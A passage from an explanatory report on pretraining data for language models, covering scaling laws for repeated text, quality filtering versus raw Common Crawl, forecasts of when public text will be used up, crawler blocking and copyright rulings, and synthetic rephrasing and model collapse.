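This estimate is probably too optimistic, because DCLM-Baseline would have only about 0.6 trillion tokens without its near-duplicates. If every near-duplicate counted as a full repeat, the run would make more than 50 passes over this text, and its 33 trillion tokens would improve the model only as much as about 9 trillion unique tokens. The loss would then rise by about 0.015, close to the increase in GPT-3's loss from being too large for its training data. The true figure should lie between the two estimates, since near-duplicates differ a little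 and the number of copies varies from page to page. R* might also differ for trillions of tokens of filtered text.

These results apply to a corpus that a developer repeats as a whole. Hernandez and colleagues found much more harm when they repeated only a small part of the data, about 100 times. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also studies partial repetition, using models with up to 344 million parameters. It warns against using such results to justify removing text in minority domains or languages with few speakers just because the text looks repetitive.

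### When more passes make a model worse

Effective data can only rise with more epochs, so the formula can't describe a model that gets worse. In the experiments, the loss of some models began to rise midway through training, for example in runs of 44 epochs, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out that Muennighoff's team left most such runs out when fitting the formula.

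Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting instead of discounting repeated tokens. The simplest version of their formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, with every repeated token counted as if it were new. The last term is the penalty, which has one new constant, P. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, because a large model can memorize a small corpus more easily. In the most detailed version, doubling the number of repeats more than doubles the penalty.

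The team fitted the formulas to hundreds of runs with models of up to 1 billion parameters, up to 6 billion distinct tokens and up to 16 epochs. As a test, they trained the model that each formula predicted would be best for a given budget. The table shows the results for 500 million distinct tokens, where lower perplexity is better:

| Compute (FLOP) | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
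|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390M | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | Effective data and parameters | 550M | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | Overfitting penalty | 700M | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700M | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Effective data and parameters | 950M | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Overfitting penalty | 2.2B | 3 | 17.73 |

The table contains two runs of a 700-million-parameter model on the same amount of distinct text. The ten-epoch run used twice the compute of the five-epoch run and did clearly worse.

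Lovelace and colleagues conclude that, beyond some amount of compute, developers should train larger models for fewer epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised increasing epochs somewhat faster than parameters as compute grows. In their test with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula prescribed reached a lower loss. Lovelace's team attributes the disagreement to a choice of method in the earlier analysis. But their own tests used at most 500 million distinct tokens, so their advice may not hold for large corpora.

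The penalty should matter less in a large training run. The models in the tests above had between 0.8 and 4.4 parameters per distinct token. A model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 would have 0.11 if it were trained on DCLM-Baseline. By the simplest formula, its penalty after 8.7 epochs would be about a fifteenth of the penalty for the 700-million-parameter model after ten epochs. That could still exceed the 0.002 estimated from effective data, and nobody has measured the penalty at this scale.

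Other researchers have proposed formulas with an overfitting term. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, splits the loss into parts caused by too few parameters, too little training and too little distinct text, and refits the formula to five published collections of language model runs. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that existing formulas are a poor guide because they don't adjust the training settings as the model and the number of epochs grow. How many repeats a model tolerates depends heavily on these settings.

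### Getting more from the same text

When text is scarce and compute is plentiful, a model trained on the text only once misses most of what it could learn from it. With 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using about 7,000 times the compute of the best single-pass run. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute, using 200 million tokens from DCLM's data and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

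With ordinary settings, the loss eventually rose as the number of epochs or parameters increased. Much stronger weight decay prevented this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. It is a form of regularization, a term for methods that keep a model from fitting its training text too closely. The usual weight decay is 0.1, but the best value for the largest models tested was 3.2. With this change, the loss kept falling as models grew larger.

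They also trained an ensemble, which is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Each model was trained on the same text, but with a different random starting point and document order. Individual models pick up somewhat different patterns, which may be why the average is better than any one of them.

| Method, with 200 million distinct tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, best number of parameters and epochs | 3.75 |
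| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of unlimited 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Ensemble with unlimited models and unlimited parameters | 3.17 |

The first figure comes from an actual model, while the others are the limits of curves fitted to the results. By this estimate, ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best method. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text.

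An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as a single model, but developers can avoid most of the extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mix of this generated text and the original text. This model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

They repeated the main experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains. Expecting those gains to last at trillions of tokens is an extrapolation, but one test came closer to actual practice. They further trained a finished Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three math benchmarks, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained once on the full 73 billion tokens with its original settings. Strong weight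 decay didn't help here, so the best method depends on the task.

### Why the best threshold depends on compute

After training on the best text several times, a developer can repeat it or add worse text that the model hasn't seen. With R* = 15, new text worth 80 percent as much per token as the best text on its first pass becomes the better choice after about four epochs, and text worth half as much does after about eleven. A looser filter is therefore better for a longer run, provided the added text has some value.

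Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* with models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and used a common filter that keeps the 10 percent that match best. In a run that processed 128 million pairs, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. In runs of more than about 450 million, the unfiltered pairs gave better results. By then, the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, but each unfiltered pair fewer than four times.

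Intermediate filters showed the same pattern. In runs of 32 million pairs, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent worked best and keeping the top 40 percent worked worst. In runs of 640 million, the order reversed. To avoid testing every threshold, Goyal and colleagues estimated how useful each tenth of the data was and how quickly it lost value with repetition, then calculated the results of combining tenths. By its fourth repetition, the best tenth was less useful than a first pass over the third-best tenth.

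These numbers don't apply to language models because they come from a training method that compares each image with many captions, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of image-caption pairs. Goyal and colleagues note that with ten times as much data, unfiltered pairs might outperform filtered ones only after many more repeats.

The evidence for text is less consistent. Nait Saada and colleagues trained language models of several sizes, for several lengths of run, to test how much text a quality classifier should keep. After allowing for noise, they found no clear relationship between compute and the best threshold. They say Mizrahi and colleagues reached a different conclusion, probably because that study relied on extrapolation.

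The benefit of filtering also depends on how noisy the text is. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and compared two filters. The first kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. It improved the results, even though the run needed almost two passes over this text. The second, strict deduplication, left 21 billion tokens, so the run made four passes, and it brought no benefit on their tasks. Filtering helped more on a noisier corpus, so they recommend reserving it for noisy data.

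### Ten passes over the best tenth

Fang and colleagues compared DCLM-Baseline with the larger collection from which its classifier had selected the top 10 percent of documents. The collection had passed only RefinedWeb's rules. Ten epochs on the selected text gave better results than one epoch on the whole collection, at several compute budgets, but only with stronger weight decay. The table gives the average score over 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline:

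| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by repeating the text ten times. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs.

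The result from Fang and colleagues supports strict filtering for runs that would otherwise go through the larger collection once, but it doesn't show that strict filtering is better at every compute budget. By the effective-data formula, ten epochs on the selected text are equivalent to 78 percent as much fresh text as one epoch on the whole collection. In a run four times as long, the choice is between 40 epochs on the selected text and four on the whole collection, and the proportion falls to 40 percent. The selected text would then have to be more than 2.5 times as useful per token to be the better choice. They expect that repeating the larger collection a few times would be better once text is much scarcer than compute.

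They also tested a compromise that keeps more copies of better documents. From a sample of 280 billion tokens, which had as many duplicates as the full corpus, they selected 138 billion for training. Using up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the others gave an average score of 41.2. Removing extra copies to include as many different documents as possible gave 40.4, and leaving the duplicates in gave 34.1. This method lets developers keep weaker documents but give them less weight than the best ones.

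### Training on unfiltered Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues tested training with no filter. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool and trained conventional models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They applied each filter to the same small sample, so the filtered text made up the same share of the raw text as it would in the whole pool. They also tuned training length and weight decay for each model.

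The test measured average loss on three collections of relatively clean text: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and a set of educational texts written by a language model. It therefore didn't favor the raw web text, most of which isn't in English.

The main experiment compared the raw sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions. RefinedWeb's rules left about 87 million tokens, and DCLM-Baseline's full process left about 14 million. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, though only for models with at least 330 million parameters. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw text. The 15-million-parameter model never did as well when trained on the raw text as on RefinedWeb's version, even after about 150 epochs.

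DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage here because 14 million tokens are very few for models of this size. The team therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left. Large enough models still did better when trained on the raw text for long enough.

For larger samples, they compared only the raw text with RefinedWeb's version. They looked for the crossing point, the shortest run on raw text that beats the best loss the same model can reach on filtered text, however long it trains. The table gives their approximate results for the model with 1 billion parameters, with the last two columns calculated from the number of epochs:

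| Raw sample | Epochs to the crossing point | Tokens seen | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

The sample grew 15-fold, but the compute needed grew about 150-fold. Larger models reached the crossing point in fewer epochs, while the 80-million-parameter model had no crossing point for the largest sample. More text therefore isn't enough to make raw data the better choice unless the model also grows.

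### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model can tolerate by adding two kinds of junk to the raw sample: random strings of letters, drawn from 10,000 made-up words, and additional web pages with their words in random order.

Both kinds harmed the smallest model, and the harm shrank as models grew. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original sample. In that case its loss was still falling when training ended. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

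Shuffled pages did hurt the prediction of a document's first token, where no earlier text shows whether the document is shuffled. This suggests that large models tolerate junk by distinguishing it from ordinary text and predicting it differently.

Mohri and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of why this takes a large model. A linear model of rank *r* can represent at most *r* independent patterns. If the data contain ρ patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is:

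error = noise + σ²(*r*+1) + … + σ²(ρ)

If *r* is at least ρ, only the noise remains, and junk patterns do no harm. A smaller model has to leave out the weakest patterns, and if junk is common enough, some of those will be useful. Language models are far more complicated, so this is only an analogy for their behavior.

False statements are a different problem, because a model can't recognize them as easily as random letters. For a question with one right answer, the team derives how much a filter lowers the loss:

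gain = −ln(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*/*c*)

Here *p* is the share of the relevant training text that supports the right answer, and the filter keeps a share *c* of this correct text and a share *w* of the wrong text. Suppose a filter keeps wrong text half as often as correct text. The gain is 0.29 if half of the relevant text is correct, but only 0.025 if 95 percent is correct. A filter that is more likely to keep wrong text than correct text increases the loss.

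To estimate how much of the web is wrong, the team had a language model check pages related to questions from four MMLU subjects. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The proportions in the other three subjects were similar or better. But the team chose subjects with rare keywords, such as astronomy and world religions, so the results are weak evidence about topics on which false claims are common.

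### The projection to 10³⁰ FLOP

Mohri and colleagues extended their crossing points to the whole of DCLM-Pool and estimated that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb's version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite, closing this gap would take about five and a half years. Mohri's team cites a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP runs by 2030, a tenth of what would be needed.

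They made the projection in two ways, once by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once by assuming four epochs. Both gave nearly the same compute, but 6ND implies very different models:

| Assumption | Parameters | Tokens seen | Epochs over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four epochs | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

Even the smaller model has about 40 times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1. The ratio of 600 comes from DeepSeek-V4, a mixture-of-experts model, and is based on active parameters only. A developer of a conventional model might choose a very different ratio.

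The extrapolation is very long, since DCLM-Pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample in the experiments. The fitted lines match the measured points very closely, but there is at most one point for each model size, and some of these are extrapolated from unfinished curves. Judging by the results for the 1-billion-parameter model, the compute needed grows with roughly the square of the pool's size. If the true exponent were 0.1 higher or lower, the estimate would change by a factor of almost three.

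Duplicates also complicate the result, because a small random sample of the web contains few of them. When Fang and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline from 20 times as many crawl files, the share of near-duplicates rose from 33 to 83 percent. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, and it is hard to say whether they would favor lighter or stricter filtering. Duplicates are more common in DCLM-Baseline than in text that has passed only RefinedWeb's rules, so strictly filtered text may be even scarcer than it looks. But the full crawl also contains spam and boilerplate with hundreds of thousands of copies, which the samples would have reduced to a few. The experiments are therefore evidence against quality filters at very high compute, but not against deduplication.

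The training settings may also have favored raw text. Mohri and colleagues tried weight decay only up to 0.5, whereas 3.2 worked best for a model of similar size in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Mohri's team used a higher learning rate, which narrows the gap, because the weights shrink at each step in proportion to the weight decay times the learning rate. That product was at most 0.0025 in Mohri's experiments, compared with 0.0032 in Kim's. But RefinedWeb's version of the smallest sample had less than half as much text as Kim's team used, so it probably needed even stronger regularization. With better settings or ensembles, filtered text might keep its lead for longer, although raw text would also gain something.

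The study covers only conventional models, while many of the largest open models now use mixture-of-experts designs. Mohri and colleagues caution that these may be less stable and need more carefully chosen data. The researchers also did no post-training, so it is unknown whether a model trained on raw text would make an equally good assistant. DCLM-Pool ends in 2022, before AI-written text became common on the web, and newer crawls may contain junk that is harder to recognize. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

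Developers also have more choices than the experiments compared. Mohri's team either kept or dropped each document and gave all the remaining ones equal weight. A developer can keep weak text but repeat good text more often, or save the best text for the end of training, as Meta did with Llama 3. Relaxing the strictest filters may also become worthwhile at far less than 10³⁰ FLOP. DCLM-Baseline has about an eighth as much text as RefinedWeb's rules would leave, so developers have to start repeating it much sooner as training runs grow.

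## How long public text will last and what can extend it

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens of text, and forecast that a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The largest published token counts are still a little over a tenth of that, and they have recently grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Many website owners now block AI crawlers, but this affects new pages more than text already in archives. Developers can extend the supply by having models rewrite existing text, which works well in tests as long as they keep plenty of the original text in the training data.

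### From Google's index to 300 trillion tokens

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) contains Epoch AI's first forecast. A revision under the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) changed most of the method, and people now usually cite its figures.

The revision starts from the indexed web, which is the set of pages that search engines list. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so the researchers inferred it from search results. They chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from the RefinedWeb corpus and asked Google how many pages contained each one. If a word appears on 1 percent of RefinedWeb's pages and Google reports 2.5 billion pages with that word, the index should have about 250 billion pages. They then converted pages to tokens and adjusted for quality and repetition:

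| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion (95% interval: 100 to 1,200 billion) |
| Raw text on those pages | 510 trillion tokens |
| Share good enough for training | 10 to 40% |
| Gain from training on the text several times | 2 to 5 times |
| Effective stock | about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval: 100 to 1,000 trillion) |

The geometric means of the two ranges are 20 percent for quality and 3.2 times for repetition. Multiplying 510 trillion by both gives about 320 trillion, close to the published estimate.

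Every step of the estimate is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues got their page counts from a Google service for programmers, and Google's ordinary search page shows only about half as many results for the same words. The method also assumes that words are as common in Google's index as in RefinedWeb, which contains only English text.

The quality range matters more, because the choice of filter alone can move the estimate across most of its published range. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1.6 percent of its pool, or 5.7 percent of the English text in it. If developers filtered every language that strictly, 510 trillion raw tokens would shrink to about 29 trillion, or an effective stock of roughly 90 trillion after allowing for repetition. RefinedWeb's rules keep 46 percent of the English text before deduplication, which would give an effective stock of about 740 trillion.

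### Two projections of demand

Epoch AI projected the size of future training datasets in two ways. One extends the historical growth rate. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and assumes developers follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Since C = 6ND and N = D/20, the number of tokens is:

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then use about 410 trillion tokens. The final projection gives both methods equal weight. Its median estimate for when the stock will be fully used is 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

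Full use means that one training run processes as much text as the whole effective stock, which includes useful repeats. Developers could still make progress after that point by enlarging their models or finding other data.

Overtraining brings the date forward, because it takes more tokens for the same compute:

| Tokens per parameter | Compute needed to use 300 trillion tokens | Epoch AI's forecast year |
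|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 |
| 100 (overtrained 5 times) | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2027 |
| 2,000 (overtrained 100 times) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

The middle column follows from the formula. Villalobos and colleagues chose the degrees of overtraining with a simple model of a developer's profits, in which demand increases as the language model improves and falls as its price rises. The most profitable ratio was close to Chinchilla's when demand was only weakly sensitive to price, and five times as high when demand was more sensitive to price. When demand was sensitive to both price and quality, the ratio was around 100 times Chinchilla's at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

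The most extreme case evidently didn't happen. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the last row requires, but no published token count has come close to 300 trillion. Developers also have reason to overtrain their largest models less than their small ones, because the extra training costs much more.

### Why the 2022 forecast gave earlier dates

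The 2022 version estimated high-quality and low-quality text separately, and assumed that a high-quality corpus would be roughly half web text and half curated sources. It estimated the text available in digitized books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed these would make up 30 to 50 percent of such a corpus. The resulting estimate for high-quality text was 9 trillion words, or about 11 to 12 trillion tokens.

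For low-quality text, they combined five estimates that differed by a factor of 1,500, from 96 trillion words in Common Crawl to 146,000 trillion words of recorded speech. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, give these median dates for using up each stock:

| Stock | Extending past growth | From projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | mid-2024 | early 2024 |
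| Low-quality text | 2032 | 2040 |

The researchers didn't take these dates to mean that AI would stall. They estimated about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, based on a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff.

Two findings raised the estimate. RefinedWeb showed that carefully filtered web text could match curated collections, at least on general English tasks, so curated sources no longer limited the total. Villalobos and colleagues say this increased the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. Experiments on repeated text by Muennighoff and colleagues then raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5.

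Llama 3 reached 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, close to the date the first forecast gave for datasets to match its estimated stock of high-quality text. The forecast was wrong that this stock would be a limit, since Qwen3 used more than twice as many tokens a year later. The error came from how the forecast defined usable text, and the revised forecast depends on a similar judgment.

### The 2024 forecast against published counts

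The largest datasets would have to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 a year to get from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 400 trillion in 2028. At that rate, they would have reached 70 to 90 trillion tokens in April 2026. The largest count published that month was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion, and the highest estimate for any earlier open model is about 40 trillion, for Llama 4 Scout.

Published counts also overstate how much human writing developers have used. They include repeats, and some include text written by models.

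The compute-based projection has held up better. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 41 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, if all its compute went into pretraining. Epoch AI reports that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, going from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP takes 2.9 years, so developers would get there in mid-2028, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025. But Mohri and colleagues still put the largest pretraining runs at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026, which would move the date to early 2029.

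The forecast date depends on both the size of the stock and the growth rate. The table starts from 33 trillion tokens in April 2026. The slowest rate is DeepSeek's from V3 to V4, the middle one is the long-run rate for leading models since GPT-3, and the fastest is Epoch AI's for all notable language models:

| Effective stock | 1.8 times a year | 2.6 times a year | 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
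| 100 trillion (about DCLM's strictness) | early 2028 | mid-2027 | early 2027 |
| 300 trillion | early 2030 | August 2028 | end of 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | early 2032 | late 2029 | late 2028 |

A tenfold error in the estimated stock of text changes the date by only 2.4 years at the middle growth rate, because the last few doublings in training set size use up most of the text. New writing would delay the middle date by only two months if the amount of data online grows about 7 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave Semafor in April 2024.

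If training sets for open models keep growing at DeepSeek's recent rate, they will use all 300 trillion tokens closer to 2030 than to 2028. Without published token counts for closed models, there is no good basis for estimating a separate date for them.

### Blocked crawlers, court cases and licenses

These estimates assume that developers can collect all public text, which is becoming harder. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that the company, which delivers web pages for nearly 20 percent of the internet, began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains in July 2025. Owners can change the setting. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* also describes a one-click block and a marketplace called Pay Per Crawl, where sites charge for access. Cloudflare sells such controls, so its accounts of the problem aren't neutral.

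Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training, and a site that blocks them can lose visitors. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reproduces a Cloudflare chart that attributes 51.8 percent of crawling to model training, 36.6 percent to mixed purposes and 8.6 percent to search. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Cloudflare plans to block mixed crawlers by default on pages with advertising, unless the crawlers' operators separate the two uses.

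Removing every Cloudflare site from the stock would bring full use forward by only about three months, if those sites hold 20 percent of its text and the growth rate is 2.6 times a year. The loss in quality could be larger, since professional publishers have the most reason to block crawlers. Blocking also can't remove pages from copies that developers already have. More crawling doesn't necessarily add text, since over half of AI crawler traffic appears to fetch pages that haven't changed, according to Cloudflare data cited by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

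US courts have so far treated the source of a copy as important. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought. He didn't extend this to the millions of books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he attributed the outcome to the plaintiffs' weak arguments and warned that such training would often be illegal. Both were district court rulings, which other judges don't have to follow.

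Books can add good text, but not much. In a sample that Villalobos and colleagues examined, the average book had about 587,000 characters, or 142,000 tokens. At that length, seven million books would contain 1 trillion tokens. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. Together they would contain around 18 trillion tokens, a little over half of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed.

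Licensed text is harder to measure. DeepSeek says V4's pretraining data includes licensed data from other providers, but it doesn't say how much.

### The shortage of Chinese text

A worldwide total can hide shortages in particular languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reported in August that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6 percent for Spanish and 5 percent for Japanese. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with outside developers. Some publishers have also begun to forbid AI training on their work.

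1.3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate would be 6.6 trillion raw tokens and about 4 trillion effective ones. These figures are rough because measures of a language's share of the web vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates for English from 20 to 59 percent.

Chinese developers also train on English text, so the shortage limits their total token counts less than it limits what their models learn from Chinese sources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V3's training data as mostly Chinese and English. In June 2026, the Chinese government responded to the shortage by announcing a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance. These datasets may be valuable even if they don't add many tokens.

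### Private text, images and video

Private text could make the supply several times larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and other closed platforms hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same number. They expected this text to delay full use of the supply by about a year and a half, even without discounting it for lower quality.

The estimates are very rough. The researchers estimated the total text on closed platforms by dividing each platform's text by its share of web traffic, which gave between 140 trillion tokens (based on Reddit) and 3,000 trillion (based on Facebook). They also converted an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but their own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about 7.

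Access is a bigger obstacle than quantity. Users wrote these messages without expecting anyone to train on them, and a model can reproduce private details. The text also belongs to competing companies, so no single developer could use it all.

Images and video would add less than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues valued an image, or a second of video, at about 30 tokens of text. They put the world's stock of images at a few hundred trillion tokens and its video at around 1,000 trillion. If most of the useful information in a video is in the speech, the video estimate is far too high. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, or at most 3.3 tokens a second. Ten years of YouTube uploads at 500 hours a minute would then give at most about 31 trillion tokens, roughly the number used in one DeepSeek-V4 training run.

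Public documents that ordinary web crawls handle badly are a more immediate source. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes extracting text from tens of millions of PDFs on subjects such as medicine, law and science, using software that reads page images and recovers formulas and tables.

Hiring people to write would be too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

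### How developers rewrite text

Models can write far more cheaply than people. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. The difficulty is producing text that a new model can learn something from.

Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data. The most common approach in pretraining is rephrasing, in which the model works from an existing document instead of inventing one. The details vary, but the process usually goes like this:

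1. **Select documents.** Developers choose good pages to get more out of them, or poor ones to clean them up.
2. **Split them into passages.** Models tend to shorten long documents when they rewrite them, so short passages lose less detail.
3. **Give instructions.** A prompt asks for a particular form, such as an encyclopedia article, a list of facts, or questions and answers.
4. **Check the result.** Another model or an automatic test compares the new version with the source and rejects it if the meaning has changed.
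5. **Filter and mix.** Developers deduplicate and score the new text, then combine it with the originals.

For example, the clinic page about the HPV vaccine lists in bullet points two doses for children before the age of 15 and three from that age. A model could turn this into a question about how many doses a 12-year-old needs, with the answer and the reason, which is closer to how people ask for the information. The check matters because if the model swapped the two numbers, training would repeat the error.

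Rewriting text takes little compute compared with training on it. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 32 billion FLOP to read one token and write another. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the new token takes 294 billion FLOP, about nine times as much. The difference in cost is smaller because chips run less efficiently when they generate text.

JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on both rephrased and newly generated text. The rephrased text consisted of web pages rewritten in different styles and as questions and answers. The new text included a model's solutions to science and engineering problems, kept only if they matched a known answer or the answer most of the model's attempts reached. Synthetic data made up more than 60 percent of the tokens in the stage after the main pretraining. The paper doesn't report a version trained without synthetic data, so the contribution of that data is unknown.

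### What controlled tests found

Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 compares rewriting with repetition directly. The team continued training an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

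All three models processed about the same amount of text. Training on ten rewritten versions worked best, but repeating a single rewritten version ten times achieved 70 percent of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from the rewriting, perhaps because it made facts easier to learn, and less from varied wording. Moonshot AI rewrote each of its actual training collections at most twice. The test covers factual recall from encyclopedia articles, so it is weak evidence about reasoning or ordinary web pages.

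Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applied rephrasing to Common Crawl. The resulting corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. A model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned high-quality pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. After 1 trillion training tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the best part of this corpus scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM-Baseline. The full corpus matched DCLM-Baseline on MMLU and had four times as many unique tokens of human text. Nvidia also changed the classifiers and filtering rules, so rephrasing accounts for only part of these results.

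*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, based on more than 1,000 trained models. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, but models trained on a mix of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in the larger runs. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch gave notably worse results on many kinds of text. Models larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily write better training text.

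These results support rephrasing as a supplement to human text, but they don't show that developers can count each rewrite of the 300 trillion tokens as another 300 trillion. A rewritten page contains few facts that weren't in the original or in the model that rewrote it, so each further version should add less. The tests also used much less text than the largest training runs.

### Model collapse

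The main theoretical objection to synthetic data is model collapse. If each new model learns from the output of the previous one, errors build up and rare information disappears. Suppose a fact appears on one page in 10,000, and a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly writes 10,000 new pages. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a model trained only on those pages can't learn it.

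*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models got worse over several generations when each trained only on text generated by the previous one. Keeping 10 percent of the original data made the damage much smaller.

The usual reply is that, in practice, developers add synthetic text to their existing data instead of replacing it. To see why this matters, suppose a "model" is only an estimate of an average, based on *T* measurements with variance σ². Its expected squared error is σ²/*T*. It then generates *T* new measurements around its estimate, and the next model learns from those.

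If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a new error of the same size. After *n* generations, the expected squared error is:

*n* × σ²/*T*

If each batch joins all the earlier ones, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the data, so it moves the estimate only 1/*n* as far. The expected squared error is then:

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × σ²/*T*

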